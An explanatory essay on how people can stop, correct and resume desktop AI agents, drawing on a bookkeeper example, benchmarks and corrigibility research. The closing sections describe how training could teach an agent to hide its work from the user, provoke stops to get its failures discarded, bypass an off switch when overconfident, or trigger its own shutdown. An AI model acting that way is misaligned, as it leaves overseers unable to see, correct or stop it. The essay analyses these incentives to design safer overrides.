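Suppose the bookkeeper forgets to click to hand back control, and the agent sits idle for ten minutes. If she has been correcting entries, an agent that resumes too early might overwrite one and lose her 30 minutes of work, so q, the probability that she has finished, would have to be above 75 percent. A few seconds without input can't justify that much confidence. If the mouse only moved slightly, resuming too early delays her by about half a minute, because she only has to reach for the mouse again, and the threshold drops below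 5 percent.

Even if the agent's next action is harmless, the harness should resume automatically only if the person did no more than move the pointer and nothing relevant has changed. Otherwise it should wait for them to click "continue".

A weakness of explicit handback is that people forget to do it and leave the task stuck, as can happen in Bytebot. A reminder on the screen or the user's phone would fix this more safely than a timer that restarts the agent.

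The "continue" button should display what the agent will do next, such as "Enter invoice 18 of 40", so that the user can catch a bad plan before it starts. The harness has to ignore the agent's own clicks on the button. After clicking it, the user will probably move the mouse a little further, which would stop the agent again if the rule is that any input stops it. The harness should therefore wait until the mouse has been still for a second or two before it resumes the task.

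### Telling the agent what the person did

The agent needs at least a new screenshot, but that shows only the visible result of the person's work. Bytebot also logs the person's clicks, drags, scrolls and typing during a takeover, along with the state of the screen before and after each action. The log uses the same format as the agent's own actions, so the model can read the person's steps much as it reads its own.

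The log doesn't contain the bookkeeper's reasons. If she drags an invoice to Harlow Print's folder, the model has to infer whether she was making an exception or correcting its confusion between two suppliers. Bytebot advises users to explain their clicks in the chat and to ask the agent afterwards to summarise what it learned. That summary is worth reading before clicking "continue", because a misunderstanding is easier to correct at that point than after ten more invoices.

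A log also raises a privacy problem. People often take over to sign in, and Bytebot warns them not to enter anything they don't want in a screenshot. Bytebot also provides a separate desktop tab, outside any task, where it records nothing. The problem is worse on a shared desktop, because during her five minutes the bookkeeper may also read her private email. A harness there should record only what she does in the programs and folders the task uses.

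*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) lets the user edit the agent's plan. It is an open-source system for research tasks such as finding economic data and plotting it. One model writes the plan as a checklist in a file called TODO.md, and another carries out the first unfinished item. The user can pause both models, change the checklist or any other file, run commands and resume. The system notifies the second model of changed files, and a viewer shows successive changes so that the user can reverse them.

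With such a checklist, the bookkeeper could tick off invoice seventeen and add "check all Harlow invoices". This tells the agent directly what she wants, whereas with a log it has to infer that from what she did. But she has to know that the checklist exists and take the time to edit it, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just grabbed the mouse. Yang and Weng tested ResearStudio only without human intervention, so their results don't show whether editing the checklist helps.

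| Method | What the agent learns | What it can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New screenshot | How the screen looks now | Changes elsewhere on the computer |
| Log of the person's actions | How she changed things | Why she changed them |
| Edited plan | What she wants next | Changes she made but didn't add to the plan |
| Typed message | Her reason | Whatever she leaves out |

The best evidence on how useful such records are comes from programming. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at a total of 181 points across 75 tasks and had another agent finish the work. The second agent always received the same half-finished files. It got either nothing else, a full log of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields such as the changed files and the latest test. They tested three models as the second agent, for a total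 of 2,172 runs.

All three records reduced the median number of actions and tool results, by 20 to 59 percent depending on the record and the model. They had less effect on whether the agent solved the task. The full log raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, while the gains from summaries and notes were statistically significant for only one of the three models. With the full log, the median first prompt was 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of notes.

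Agents that had only the files needed the most steps when the interruption came just after the first agent had responded to a failed test. The files didn't show what the first agent had tried or why it had changed course. A desktop agent that sees only a new screenshot is in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because the first worker in this study was also an agent, so its log covered everything it had done on the task, and it had no objection to the plan. KC and Budathoki also told the second agent to treat the records as history and check them against the files, which is good advice for a log of the bookkeeper's actions too.

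### Whether agents return to the right work

Even with a good procedure, the model must take in the change and then return to the unfinished work. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests how well agents take in the change, using InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks. The researchers ran each task with an incomplete, wrong or overly narrow request. They then replayed the run, stopped it 60 percent of the way through, sent the agent the correction and counted how many more actions it needed.

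Agents that succeeded usually did so quickly. After a message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50 percent of the tasks within ten actions and 55 percent within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40 to 44 percent, and Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, reached about 23 percent. An agent that hasn't adapted within ten actions probably won't, so the bookkeeper should watch the first invoice after a handback more closely than later ones.

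The timing of the message affected the models differently. Opus completed 16 more tasks when the message came 80 percent of the way through the task than when it came at 20 percent, while Sonnet completed eight fewer. When a correction comes late, the model has more finished work to build on but may also have more to undo. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better at both.

InterruptBench interrupts agents with messages, not takeovers. The messages leave the web page unchanged and all the agent's progress valid, whereas a person who takes the mouse changes the page, often without explanation. In one test, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave it a new starting point. The agent left the old one in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. If an agent can overlook a field after a message about that field, it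 may well overlook one that a person changed without comment.

In Liu, Cheng and colleagues' *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026), the surroundings do change. A simulated robot visits a series of targets in a building, breaks off for a more urgent errand, and then continues to the next target from wherever the errand left it. On one of the three datasets, the paper's own method reached 51.7 percent of targets overall, compared with 49.6 percent for a rival method called MTU3D. But it did worse on the first target after the errand, reaching it 49.0 percent of the time compared with 56.1 percent for MTU3D. Because an overall success rate can hide a weakness in resuming, tests of agents should report success after an interruption separately.

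An agent that resumes a task once may not manage it again. When the researchers interrupted a series twice, their method's success in resuming fell from 32.5 to 17.5 percent on one dataset and from 53.8 to 38.7 percent on another, but rose from 44 to 66 percent on the third. The robot had an easier job than a desktop agent because interruptions came only between targets, never during a movement. The system also repeated the next instruction when it was time to resume, so the robot didn't have to remember what was left.

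Voice agents have to remember to resume after an interruption, and many don't. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents by interrupting them while they read out a list of five results. In 20 cases the user asked the agent to pause, and in another 20 the user asked a question. All the agents had instructions to resume afterwards. On average, they resumed in 74 percent of cases after a pause but in only 49 percent after a question, although they always answered the question.

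Gemini 3.8 Live resumed its report after 90 percent of the pauses but left out 43 percent of the results. He et al. point out that an agent can skip results if it assumes the user has heard everything it has sent, including audio that the user's device hasn't played yet. A desktop agent could skip an invoice for the same reason, by treating an action it has sent as confirmed. OpenAI's GPT Live 1.0 left out no results after a pause and 7 percent after a question, so the problem isn't inherent in voice agents.

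If desktop agents behave similarly, when a bookkeeper asks "What's the tax on this one?" before handing back control, the agent may answer her but not resume filing the invoices. The harness can guard against this by keeping its own list of unfinished invoices and including it in the next request to the model. It shouldn't mark the task as finished while invoices remain on the list, unless she has ended the task.

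*ProSoftArena* (2026) comes closest to testing a real takeover. An expert watched an agent use the code editor VS Code, took over when it made a serious mistake, and then let it continue from the corrected state. GPT-5 completed 26.7 percent of the harder tasks alone and 73.3 percent with takeovers. For Qwen2.5-VL, a weaker model, the rate rose from 6.7 to 66.7 percent. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 15 harder tasks.

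The improvement may come more from the expert's help than from the agent's ability to resume. The expert spent an average of 47.5 seconds helping GPT-5 with each harder task, while people doing tasks of that level alone took an average of 83.1 seconds across all the programs in the benchmark. On the easier tasks, helping took 16.0 seconds and doing the whole task took 14.8. GPT-5 also needed 2.9 takeovers per harder task, so one correction was often not enough.

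A better test would have the expert make the same correction every time, then let the agent continue with only a new screenshot, with a log of the correction, or with a one-line explanation. The researchers could then count how often the agent repeated a finished step, skipped an unfinished one, or undid the correction.

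## Whether a person can still stop a faster or unattended agent

The bookkeeper can stop the agent at invoice seventeen because she has come back to her desk and seen the wrong supplier's name. If the agent worked a hundred times faster, it would have filed all forty invoices before she sat down. If it sent them straight to an online accounting service, she might see nothing on her screen, and then even a perfect override wouldn't help because she wouldn't know to use it.

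### How many actions the agent completes before it stops

Suppose the agent makes a mistake and keeps working. Let t_notice be the time until the person realises that something is wrong, and t_react the time she then takes to move the mouse or press a key. Let t_stop be the stop latency. If the agent carries out r actions per second, the number it completes after the mistake is about

**r × (t_notice + t_react + t_stop)**

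If the bookkeeper is watching, she might notice in two seconds and reach the mouse one second later. If the agent then takes half a second to stop, the total is 3.5 seconds. In that time, an agent that acts once every five seconds completes 0.7 more actions on average, while one that takes 20 actions a second completes 70.

The table uses the same t_react and t_stop throughout, except in the last column, where t_stop is zero:

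| What the bookkeeper is doing | t_notice | One action every 5 seconds | 20 actions a second | 20 a second, instant stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the agent | 2 seconds | 0.7 | 70 | 60 |
| Working and checking now and then | 15 seconds | 3.3 | 330 | 320 |
| Out of the room | 10 minutes | 120 | 12,030 | 12,020 |

A faster detector can reduce only t_stop. Eliminating that delay prevents ten of the fast agent's actions in every row, which still leaves 60 when the bookkeeper is watching closely. To keep the total below ten, she would have to notice the mistake and react within half a second.

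The fast agent may also finish before the bookkeeper can stop it. If each invoice takes ten actions, the slow agent needs 19 minutes for the remaining twenty-three and the fast one needs 11.5 seconds, so the fast agent will already be done if she notices after 15 seconds.

The formula counts actions but doesn't measure the harm they cause. It counts seventy keystrokes in an unsubmitted form as more than a single payment, even though the keystrokes are easy to delete and the payment may be hard to recover.

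### How fast agents act

In 2025, agents were slow enough that people usually had time to intervene. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job the paper estimates should take a typical user less than 30 seconds. In the paper's tests of Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 desktop tasks, calls to the model for planning and checking results took up 75 to 94 percent of the time. On one task, the agent used its maximum of 50 steps in just over 40 minutes, or about 48 seconds per step. At that pace, a user who needed 15 seconds to notice a mistake would usually have caught it before the next step.

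Newer agents are much faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, averages 19.1 actions and 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task, or one action every 4.7 seconds. The median step in a test of *UI-Mate* (2026), an open-weight desktop agent, took 3.03 seconds. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, a redesigned controller cut the median delay by 85.5 percent compared with Agent S3, the successor to Agent S2.

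Hardware and model size still greatly affect an agent's speed. *PastForward* (2026) reports about 11 seconds per step for a conventional agent running on a phone. A small phone agent in *GUI-JEPA* (2026) ran on a data-centre processor at 207 milliseconds per step, or almost five steps a second. That figure comes from saved test screens, so it excludes app response time.

None of these models selects 20 actions a second, but a harness can execute a batch of actions or a short program at that speed. Aggarwal and colleagues built a fast input system that carried out each of four test actions and returned a screenshot in under 50 milliseconds. Typing 100 characters took about 30 milliseconds. Standard systems took two to three seconds per action, mostly because they wait a fixed time for the screen to settle. Those waits also give a person time to step in.

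With faster input, Astra's average time rose to 99.0 seconds, partly because screenshots arrived before programs had finished responding and Astra had to request new ones. The agent therefore acts in quick bursts with long gaps between them. At the standard speed, its 19.1 actions came in 5.9 batches, or about three actions every 15 seconds. At 20 actions a second, each batch would take about 0.15 seconds, so a person could stop the agent between batches but hardly ever during one. One configuration of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged almost 13 actions per batch, which could be enough to fill in and submit an invoice.

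### How long people need

People can't speed up their reactions much. Someone waiting for a light to change takes about a quarter of a second to press a button, but a bookkeeper first has to work out that an entry is wrong. The keystroke-level model, a method from 1980 for estimating how long computer tasks take, allows 1.35 seconds for mental preparation and 0.4 seconds for moving a hand from the keyboard to the mouse. The one second in the table is therefore optimistic.

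Automated driving provides evidence of how quickly people can resume work they have handed over to a machine. In simulator experiments, drivers usually take back control within a few seconds of an urgent alarm, but take longer if they are holding a phone. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds when asked to take over without any urgency. UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk.

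These times are measured from an alarm or a request, so they are closest to t_react. When an agent enters the wrong supplier without raising an alarm, the time the person takes to notice must be added. If the bookkeeper needed ten seconds to react instead of one, the fast agent would complete 250 actions while she was watching it, up from 70 in the table.

### How people supervise agents

In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers instructed the agent to put two wrong scores in each column, and participants lost points for any that remained. In each eight-minute session, participants switched tasks about 12 or 13 times and spent 9 to 13 seconds on the spreadsheet each time. If each switch was one look at the agent, they looked away for 23 to 31 seconds at a time. A mistake at a random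 moment in that gap would go unseen for 12 to 15 seconds on average, even if they spotted it as soon as they looked.

Users often missed the agent's errors. With an ordinary chat window, 2.51 errors remained per session, compared with 2.32 with a small text display that was always visible and 1.31 with Sidekick, the researchers' own system. Sidekick uses a second model to compare the screen before and after each action. Its display changes from green to yellow, orange and red as failed actions accumulate, and it pauses the agent after more than eight failures in a row.

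Participants didn't check the agent significantly more often or for longer with Sidekick, so it probably helped them look at the right time. Sidekick also replays the agent's work when the user returns, and the study can't separate the effect of the replay from that of the colours. One participant felt that the plain text display "made it seem everything was fine" because its colour never changed.

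Sidekick's automatic pause helps when an agent is stuck, but it wouldn't reliably catch a wrong supplier, because the second model can make the same mistake as the agent. Nine failed actions in a row also take 45 seconds at one action every five seconds.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied "agent micro-waits", which are too short for users to start other serious work. Ten of the 12 daily agent users they interviewed often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But the interviewees mostly found the agent's running account of its reasoning illegible, so they could still miss errors while watching.

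The researchers then observed 16 people making short videos or web prototypes. In the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and participants left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35 percent of the waiting time on other tabs. With Sidecar, a side chat next to the agent, they left in 7 of 63 waits and spent 13 percent of the time on other tabs.

Participants also used Sidecar to plan their next steps, so staying on the tab doesn't necessarily mean they were supervising the agent. But Sidecar did list decisions the agent had made where the user's instructions were unclear. For the bookkeeper, the list might include "Treated Harlow Print and Harlow Paper as one supplier", which would be easier to catch than a wrong name in the fortieth form. Participants reported more mental effort with Sidecar, and the researchers didn't measure whether it helped people stop mistakes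 in time.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines everyday use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each action to stepping in when needed.

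That interpretation is plausible, and it would make the override more important as users gain experience. But the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes users missed or how long they took to notice the others. Many interruptions also weren't about preventing harm. In 32 percent of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

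The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch an agent closely for that long. An agent can also work while its user is away, and Codex can do so even when the screen is locked.

Running several agents makes the problem worse. Suppose the bookkeeper has four agents and checks them in turn, one every 30 seconds. She sees each agent once every two minutes, so a mistake goes unnoticed for a minute on average. In that minute, an agent that acts every five seconds completes 12 actions, and one that executes 20 a second completes 1,200. She also has to know which agent to stop. A reserved key that stops all of them is safest in an emergency, although she then has to restart the three that were working correctly.

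### Work that a mouse movement doesn't reach

Agents increasingly do their work without the mouse. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there is no connector, it uses the browser, and it uses other programs on the screen only as a last resort. Connectors are faster and more reliable than clicking.

It also removes much of what would prompt the bookkeeper to intervene. If the agent never clicks, she can't see it choose the wrong supplier on screen. The window rule, which pauses a background agent when she uses its program, can't apply because there is no window. She can still press a reserved stop key, but she would have to learn of the mistake some other way, such as from a list of the agent's recent actions.

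The harness then has to apply the stop to everything the agent has started, wherever it runs:

| Where the agent works | What could continue if the harness stopped only the mouse | What a full stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | The current command and any programs it launched | End them as a group |
| Connector | Requests that the service has already accepted | Cancel what it can and list the rest |
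| Cloud server | The whole task | Tell the server to stop and wait for confirmation |
| Other agents it started | Those agents and their tools | Stop each one |
| Schedule | The next planned run | Suspend it until the user decides |

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes rules for such a stop, based mainly on the experience of building a harness called Crewroom. After a stop, the harness must not start any tool or send a new request to the model. It must also withdraw any open approval requests. Otherwise, the bookkeeper could stop a payment and then restart it by clicking "Allow" in an approval box that was still on the screen.

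In Joshi's tests of one Crewroom mode, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work in all three trials. A user would have believed that t_stop was close to zero when it was up to 30 seconds. The harness should therefore display "Stopping" until every part has confirmed that it stopped, and name any part that hasn't.

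A cloud server can't receive a stop command when the connection is down. One solution is a lease, which lets the server continue only while it receives regular renewals from the user's computer. With a ten-second lease, the server would stop within ten seconds of losing contact. The fast agent could still take 200 actions in that time, and a brief Wi-Fi failure would halt an overnight task. A developer could reduce these interruptions by requiring a current lease only for steps such as payments.

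An agent that runs unattended also needs a stop control that works remotely. Summer Yue didn't have one when OpenClaw was deleting her emails. A phone app should send the stop command directly to the harness and show whether it worked.

### Slowing down before irreversible steps

The formula also gives a speed limit. Suppose the bookkeeper checks the agent now and then, needs 16.5 seconds in total to stop it, and can tolerate one more wrong payment after the first. The agent should make at most one payment every 16.5 seconds. At that rate, forty payments would take 11 minutes, but the agent could still enter the invoices at full speed.

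A speed limit works poorly when the user is away. If she needs ten minutes to notice a mistake, the agent has to be limited to about one payment every ten minutes, and forty payments take almost seven hours.

The harness could also make the agent take one action at a time, with a new screenshot after each. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. Its score stayed at 91.6 percent, but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. The delay would be much shorter if the harness did this only near payments. Taking one action at a time would help only if the person was watching or a separate program checked each screenshot.

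### Delaying payments instead

Delayed commitment adds less time than a speed limit because the payments can wait together. The agent puts each payment in an outbox, and the harness sends it only after the delay, as some email programs hold a message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it. If the delay is longer than the bookkeeper needs to notice and stop a mistake, no wrong payment goes out. With a 20-second delay, the last of the forty payments leaves 20 seconds after the agent prepares it, instead of at the end of an 11-minute queue.

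When the user is away, the outbox can hold its contents until she returns or until a fixed time, such as five o'clock. This also delays anything that depends on a payment, such as an urgent order that a supplier might not ship until the money arrives. The outbox has to be outside the agent's control, and stopping the agent has to freeze the outbox too.

Delaying a payment works best when the bank or the accounting program supports scheduled payments. If the agent pays by clicking "Pay" on a website, the harness can delay only the click, and the page may change or the login may expire during the delay.

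### Previews and confirmation

A preview lets the bookkeeper check a list of payments before any are sent. The list should show suppliers, amounts and bank details, because a summary such as "Pay 40 invoices" gives her nothing to check. Once she approves the list, the harness can block any payment that doesn't match it.

When an agent requires confirmation, it asks the user about individual actions, and people pay less attention to such requests when there are many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, but it isn't conclusive, because they may also reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach.

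Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone using an agent to pay real suppliers. The decline is still a good reason for agents to ask for permission rarely.

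Asking only about irreversible actions could make requests rare enough. In Anthropic's earlier study, Claude classified 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled actions as irreversible. At that rate, users would see about one request per task in GPT-6 Astra's longer desktop tasks, which average about 149 actions at its high reasoning setting. The share would be higher for an accounting agent like the bookkeeper's, because it makes payments, while almost half of the sampled actions came from software development.

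Auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. That is much better than the testers did, although Anthropic is evaluating its own product. The check may be less effective against an ordinary-looking payment to the wrong supplier, because making a payment isn't dangerous in itself. Users also have less reason to watch when they get fewer requests, so they may take longer to notice what the check misses.

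Neither a preview nor a confirmation helps if nobody is there to answer. Joshi recommends that a harness track whether someone is present, and that an unwatched agent refuse steps that need a person. The bookkeeper's agent could enter all the invoices during lunch and leave the payments for her to approve. This delays the payments by an hour, but she doesn't have to rely on a timer.

### Whether sandboxing matters more

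There is a good argument for putting the effort into containment instead of a live override. Total damage depends on how many wrong actions the agent completes and how much harm each one does. An override reduces only the number of wrong actions, and only if someone notices. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so it reduces the harm per action however fast the agent works and whether or not anyone is watching.

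The bookkeeper could give the agent a copy of the accounts and a login that can prepare payments but not send them. Even 12,000 wrong actions would then leave the real accounts untouched. OpenAI and Anthropic already advise developers to run agents in isolated environments. A shared desktop may lack this protection. Anthropic warns that Cowork's computer use has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications.

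The main reply is that an agent doing useful work eventually has to act outside the sandbox. Suppliers need real money, and the firm needs the entries in its real accounts. A spending limit blocks a million-dollar payment, but not a payment of the normal amount to the wrong Harlow company. Someone who spots that mistake needs a way to stop the next payment.

Undoing an error also depends on a person noticing it, because agents often fail to find their own earlier errors. Actions that are easy to reverse one at a time can also take a long time to reverse in bulk. If the fast agent made 12,000 changes while the bookkeeper was out of the room, checking each for ten seconds would take her more than 33 hours. Restoring a backup would be quicker, but it would also erase anything her colleagues had entered since the backup was made.

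The usefulness of an override depends on how fast the agent acts and whether anyone is watching. If the agent acts every few seconds while its user watches, grabbing the mouse can prevent most of the damage. If it takes 20 actions a second or runs overnight, the developer should first restrict what it can access and delay any irreversible actions. The override is then mainly useful for stopping delayed actions, such as payments that haven't been sent yet.

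## Whether an agent has reasons to avoid being stopped

An override that copes with slow hooks and moving windows could still fail if the agent worked against it. An agent could learn to do this without fearing being switched off. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, which makes any behaviour that earned more reward more likely, and an interrupted task usually earns less than a finished one.

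### How training can reward avoiding a stop

Suppose a developer trains an invoice agent on a simulated desktop, where a simulated user sometimes takes the mouse. The agent can enter each invoice in a visible window, or it can minimise the window and fill in the form through the accessibility interface. A finished invoice earns an average reward of 1 in the visible window and 0.8 in the minimised one, where the agent makes more mistakes. An interrupted invoice earns nothing. The user interrupts 40 percent of the visible entries but only 10 percent of the minimised ones, because she sees less of them.

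Without interruptions, the agent would earn more by keeping the window visible. With interruptions, it earns an average of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 with the window visible and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with it minimised. Training therefore makes the agent hide its work more often, which makes it worse at entering invoices and harder to supervise, although the developer never rewarded it for hiding.

The developer could discard the interrupted runs, which would bring the averages back to 1 and 0.8. But then an agent could get its failures discarded by provoking a stop whenever an invoice was going badly, for instance by jerking the pointer around until the user grabbed the mouse. And if users stopped every wrong payment in time, the remaining runs would contain no wrong payments, so the agent would never learn to avoid them. The developer wants the agent to learn that the supplier's name was wrong but not to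 learn to avoid getting caught, and a single reward for the whole run doesn't separate the two.

### Safely interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), assume that the reward for the task itself is correct and ask how to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors.

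Their solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. A function I specifies whether to interrupt the agent in a given situation. An interruption policy, π_INT, specifies what it does while interrupted, such as holding still. A number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often an interruption takes effect. If π is the agent's normal policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, the agent actually follows

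**θ × I × π_INT + (1 − θ × I) × π**

The agent follows the interruption policy π_INT with probability θ × I and its normal policy π the rest of the time. It is safely interruptible if, for any I and any π_INT, θ can rise towards 1 while π still comes to perform as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Such an agent eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before.

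Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation, already avoids penalizing an action because an interruption followed it. After an action, it updates the estimate using the reward and the value of the best action available next, even if the agent then does something else. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so if an interruption forces the agent to hold still, Sarsa counts that against the previous action. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by making Sarsa use an action drawn from the agent's normal policy instead of the forced one.

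In the invoice example, the agent first opens the form in one of the two windows and then submits it. An interruption makes it hold still instead of submitting. Leaving aside discounting and random exploration, the algorithms arrive at these values:

| Algorithm | Next action it counts | Visible window | Minimised window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sarsa | The one the agent took, even if forced | 0.6 | 0.72 |
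| Modified Sarsa | One from the agent's normal policy | 1 | 0.8 |

Only the unmodified Sarsa agent learns to minimise the window. Q-learning would make the same mistake if the training software treated the interruption as a desktop event, such as the form closing, because Q-learning averages over such events.

The proof for these algorithms assumes that there is a finite number of situations and that the agent can get from any of them to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A desktop with access to a bank account doesn't meet the second assumption. The agent also has to keep trying every action in every situation, so θ has to stay below 1 during training, which means the agent ignores some stops. In one of the paper's schedules, θ is 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and c is a constant of at most 1. If c is 1, the agent still has a one in ten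 chance of ignoring a stop on its hundredth visit, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when a bookkeeper is trying to stop a payment.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. That result allows for permanent mistakes.

The definition covers interruptions for any reason, so it treats accidental and deliberate touches of the mouse alike. Even after a month of accidental bumps, an agent with this property wouldn't learn to prefer hours when nobody is near the desk. That is appropriate, because the accidents carry no information about invoices. But the agent wouldn't learn from deliberate stops either. If the bookkeeper stops it ten times for confusing Harlow Print with Harlow Paper, it has to learn the difference some other way, such as from the reward or her instructions.

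Acting as though nobody will interrupt also has a drawback, because the agent might start dragging a file just before the bookkeeper is due back from lunch. Orseau and Armstrong leave predictable interruptions like this, which an agent should prepare for, to future work.

### The off-switch game

An agent could instead treat a stop as evidence about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision by a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

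Suppose the agent is 80 percent sure that a payment is correct. A correct payment is worth 10 to the bookkeeper, a wrong one costs her 30, and no payment is worth 0. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the agent waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the payment if it is correct and blocks it if it is wrong, so the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent does better by letting her stop it because she can tell whether the payment is correct and the agent can't be sure.

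Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the human always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either way. The advantage shrinks when she makes mistakes or the agent is confident. In this table, a mistake means either blocking a correct payment or allowing a wrong one:

| Agent's confidence in the payment | Pay at once | Wait, no mistakes | Wait, 10% mistakes | Mistake rate above which waiting is worse |
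|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.6 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2.9% |

If the bookkeeper is wrong one time in ten, the less confident agent should still wait, while the more confident one expects better results from bypassing her. It might be right if its confidence is justified. But if it is wrong about how much it knows, it will bypass her when she is most needed.

The paper derives a general formula for an agent whose belief about the action's value, U, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

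**Advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)**

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. E is the average over the agent's belief. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow what is good for her. The second is the expected loss if her corrections were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

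*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the agent might hold and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions are usually unrealistic. The agent's choice then depends on five statistics.

Developers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. An agent that has no idea which payments its user wants can't pick a sensible one to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty made the robot less useful, and more so when it had more actions to choose from.

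In this model, an accidental touch can only take value away, because it is unrelated to whether the payment is correct. Suppose the bookkeeper never makes a mistake, but bumps to the desk block some payments at random. The agent that is 80 percent confident should still leave the override on unless bumps block more than 75 percent of payments. For the agent that is 99 percent confident, the limit is about 3 percent. Besides wasting time, false alarms can therefore give a confident agent a reason to get around the override.

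The harness can reduce this effect by telling the model whether the stop came from the reserved stop key or only from a slight mouse movement. The harness should enforce the stop in both cases, and the cause should affect only what the model concludes from it.

The game also assumes that the human sees the plan and responds. With a physical override, the agent continues unless someone stops it, so wrong payments can go through if the bookkeeper has left the room. If the agent knows she is away, it learns nothing by leaving the override on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that if the robot can find out what the human wants from other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself.

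### What a corrigible agent would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set a broader standard. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive the people in charge of it.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
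- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

A corrigible invoice agent would tell the bookkeeper if it noticed the mouse listener had stopped working. If it wrote a script to enter invoices faster, it would make sure the override also stopped the script.

Soares and colleagues try to design a goal for an agent with a shutdown button. The goal should make the agent do its normal work until someone presses the button, and then shut down. It should give the agent no incentive to prevent or cause a press. The agent should create other agents only if they also obey the button.

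The paper examines a method called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being shut down. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent gets the value it would have expected without the press, so it has no reason to try to prevent the press. The agent does shut down when it should, but the method fails in two other ways.

The agent won't give up anything, however small, to make other programs obey the button. If adding a stop check to its invoice script took one extra second, it would leave the check out, because the compensation covers whatever it loses in a shutdown, including the loss from a script that keeps running.

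The agent also plans as though nobody will press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The agent expects 5 points if it just watches the coin. It expects 10 if it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, because it counts only the cases where the button stays unpressed, and in all of those the coin landed heads. Discarding interrupted runs in training has the same flaw, because an agent could improve its record by getting itself stopped whenever it was about to fail.

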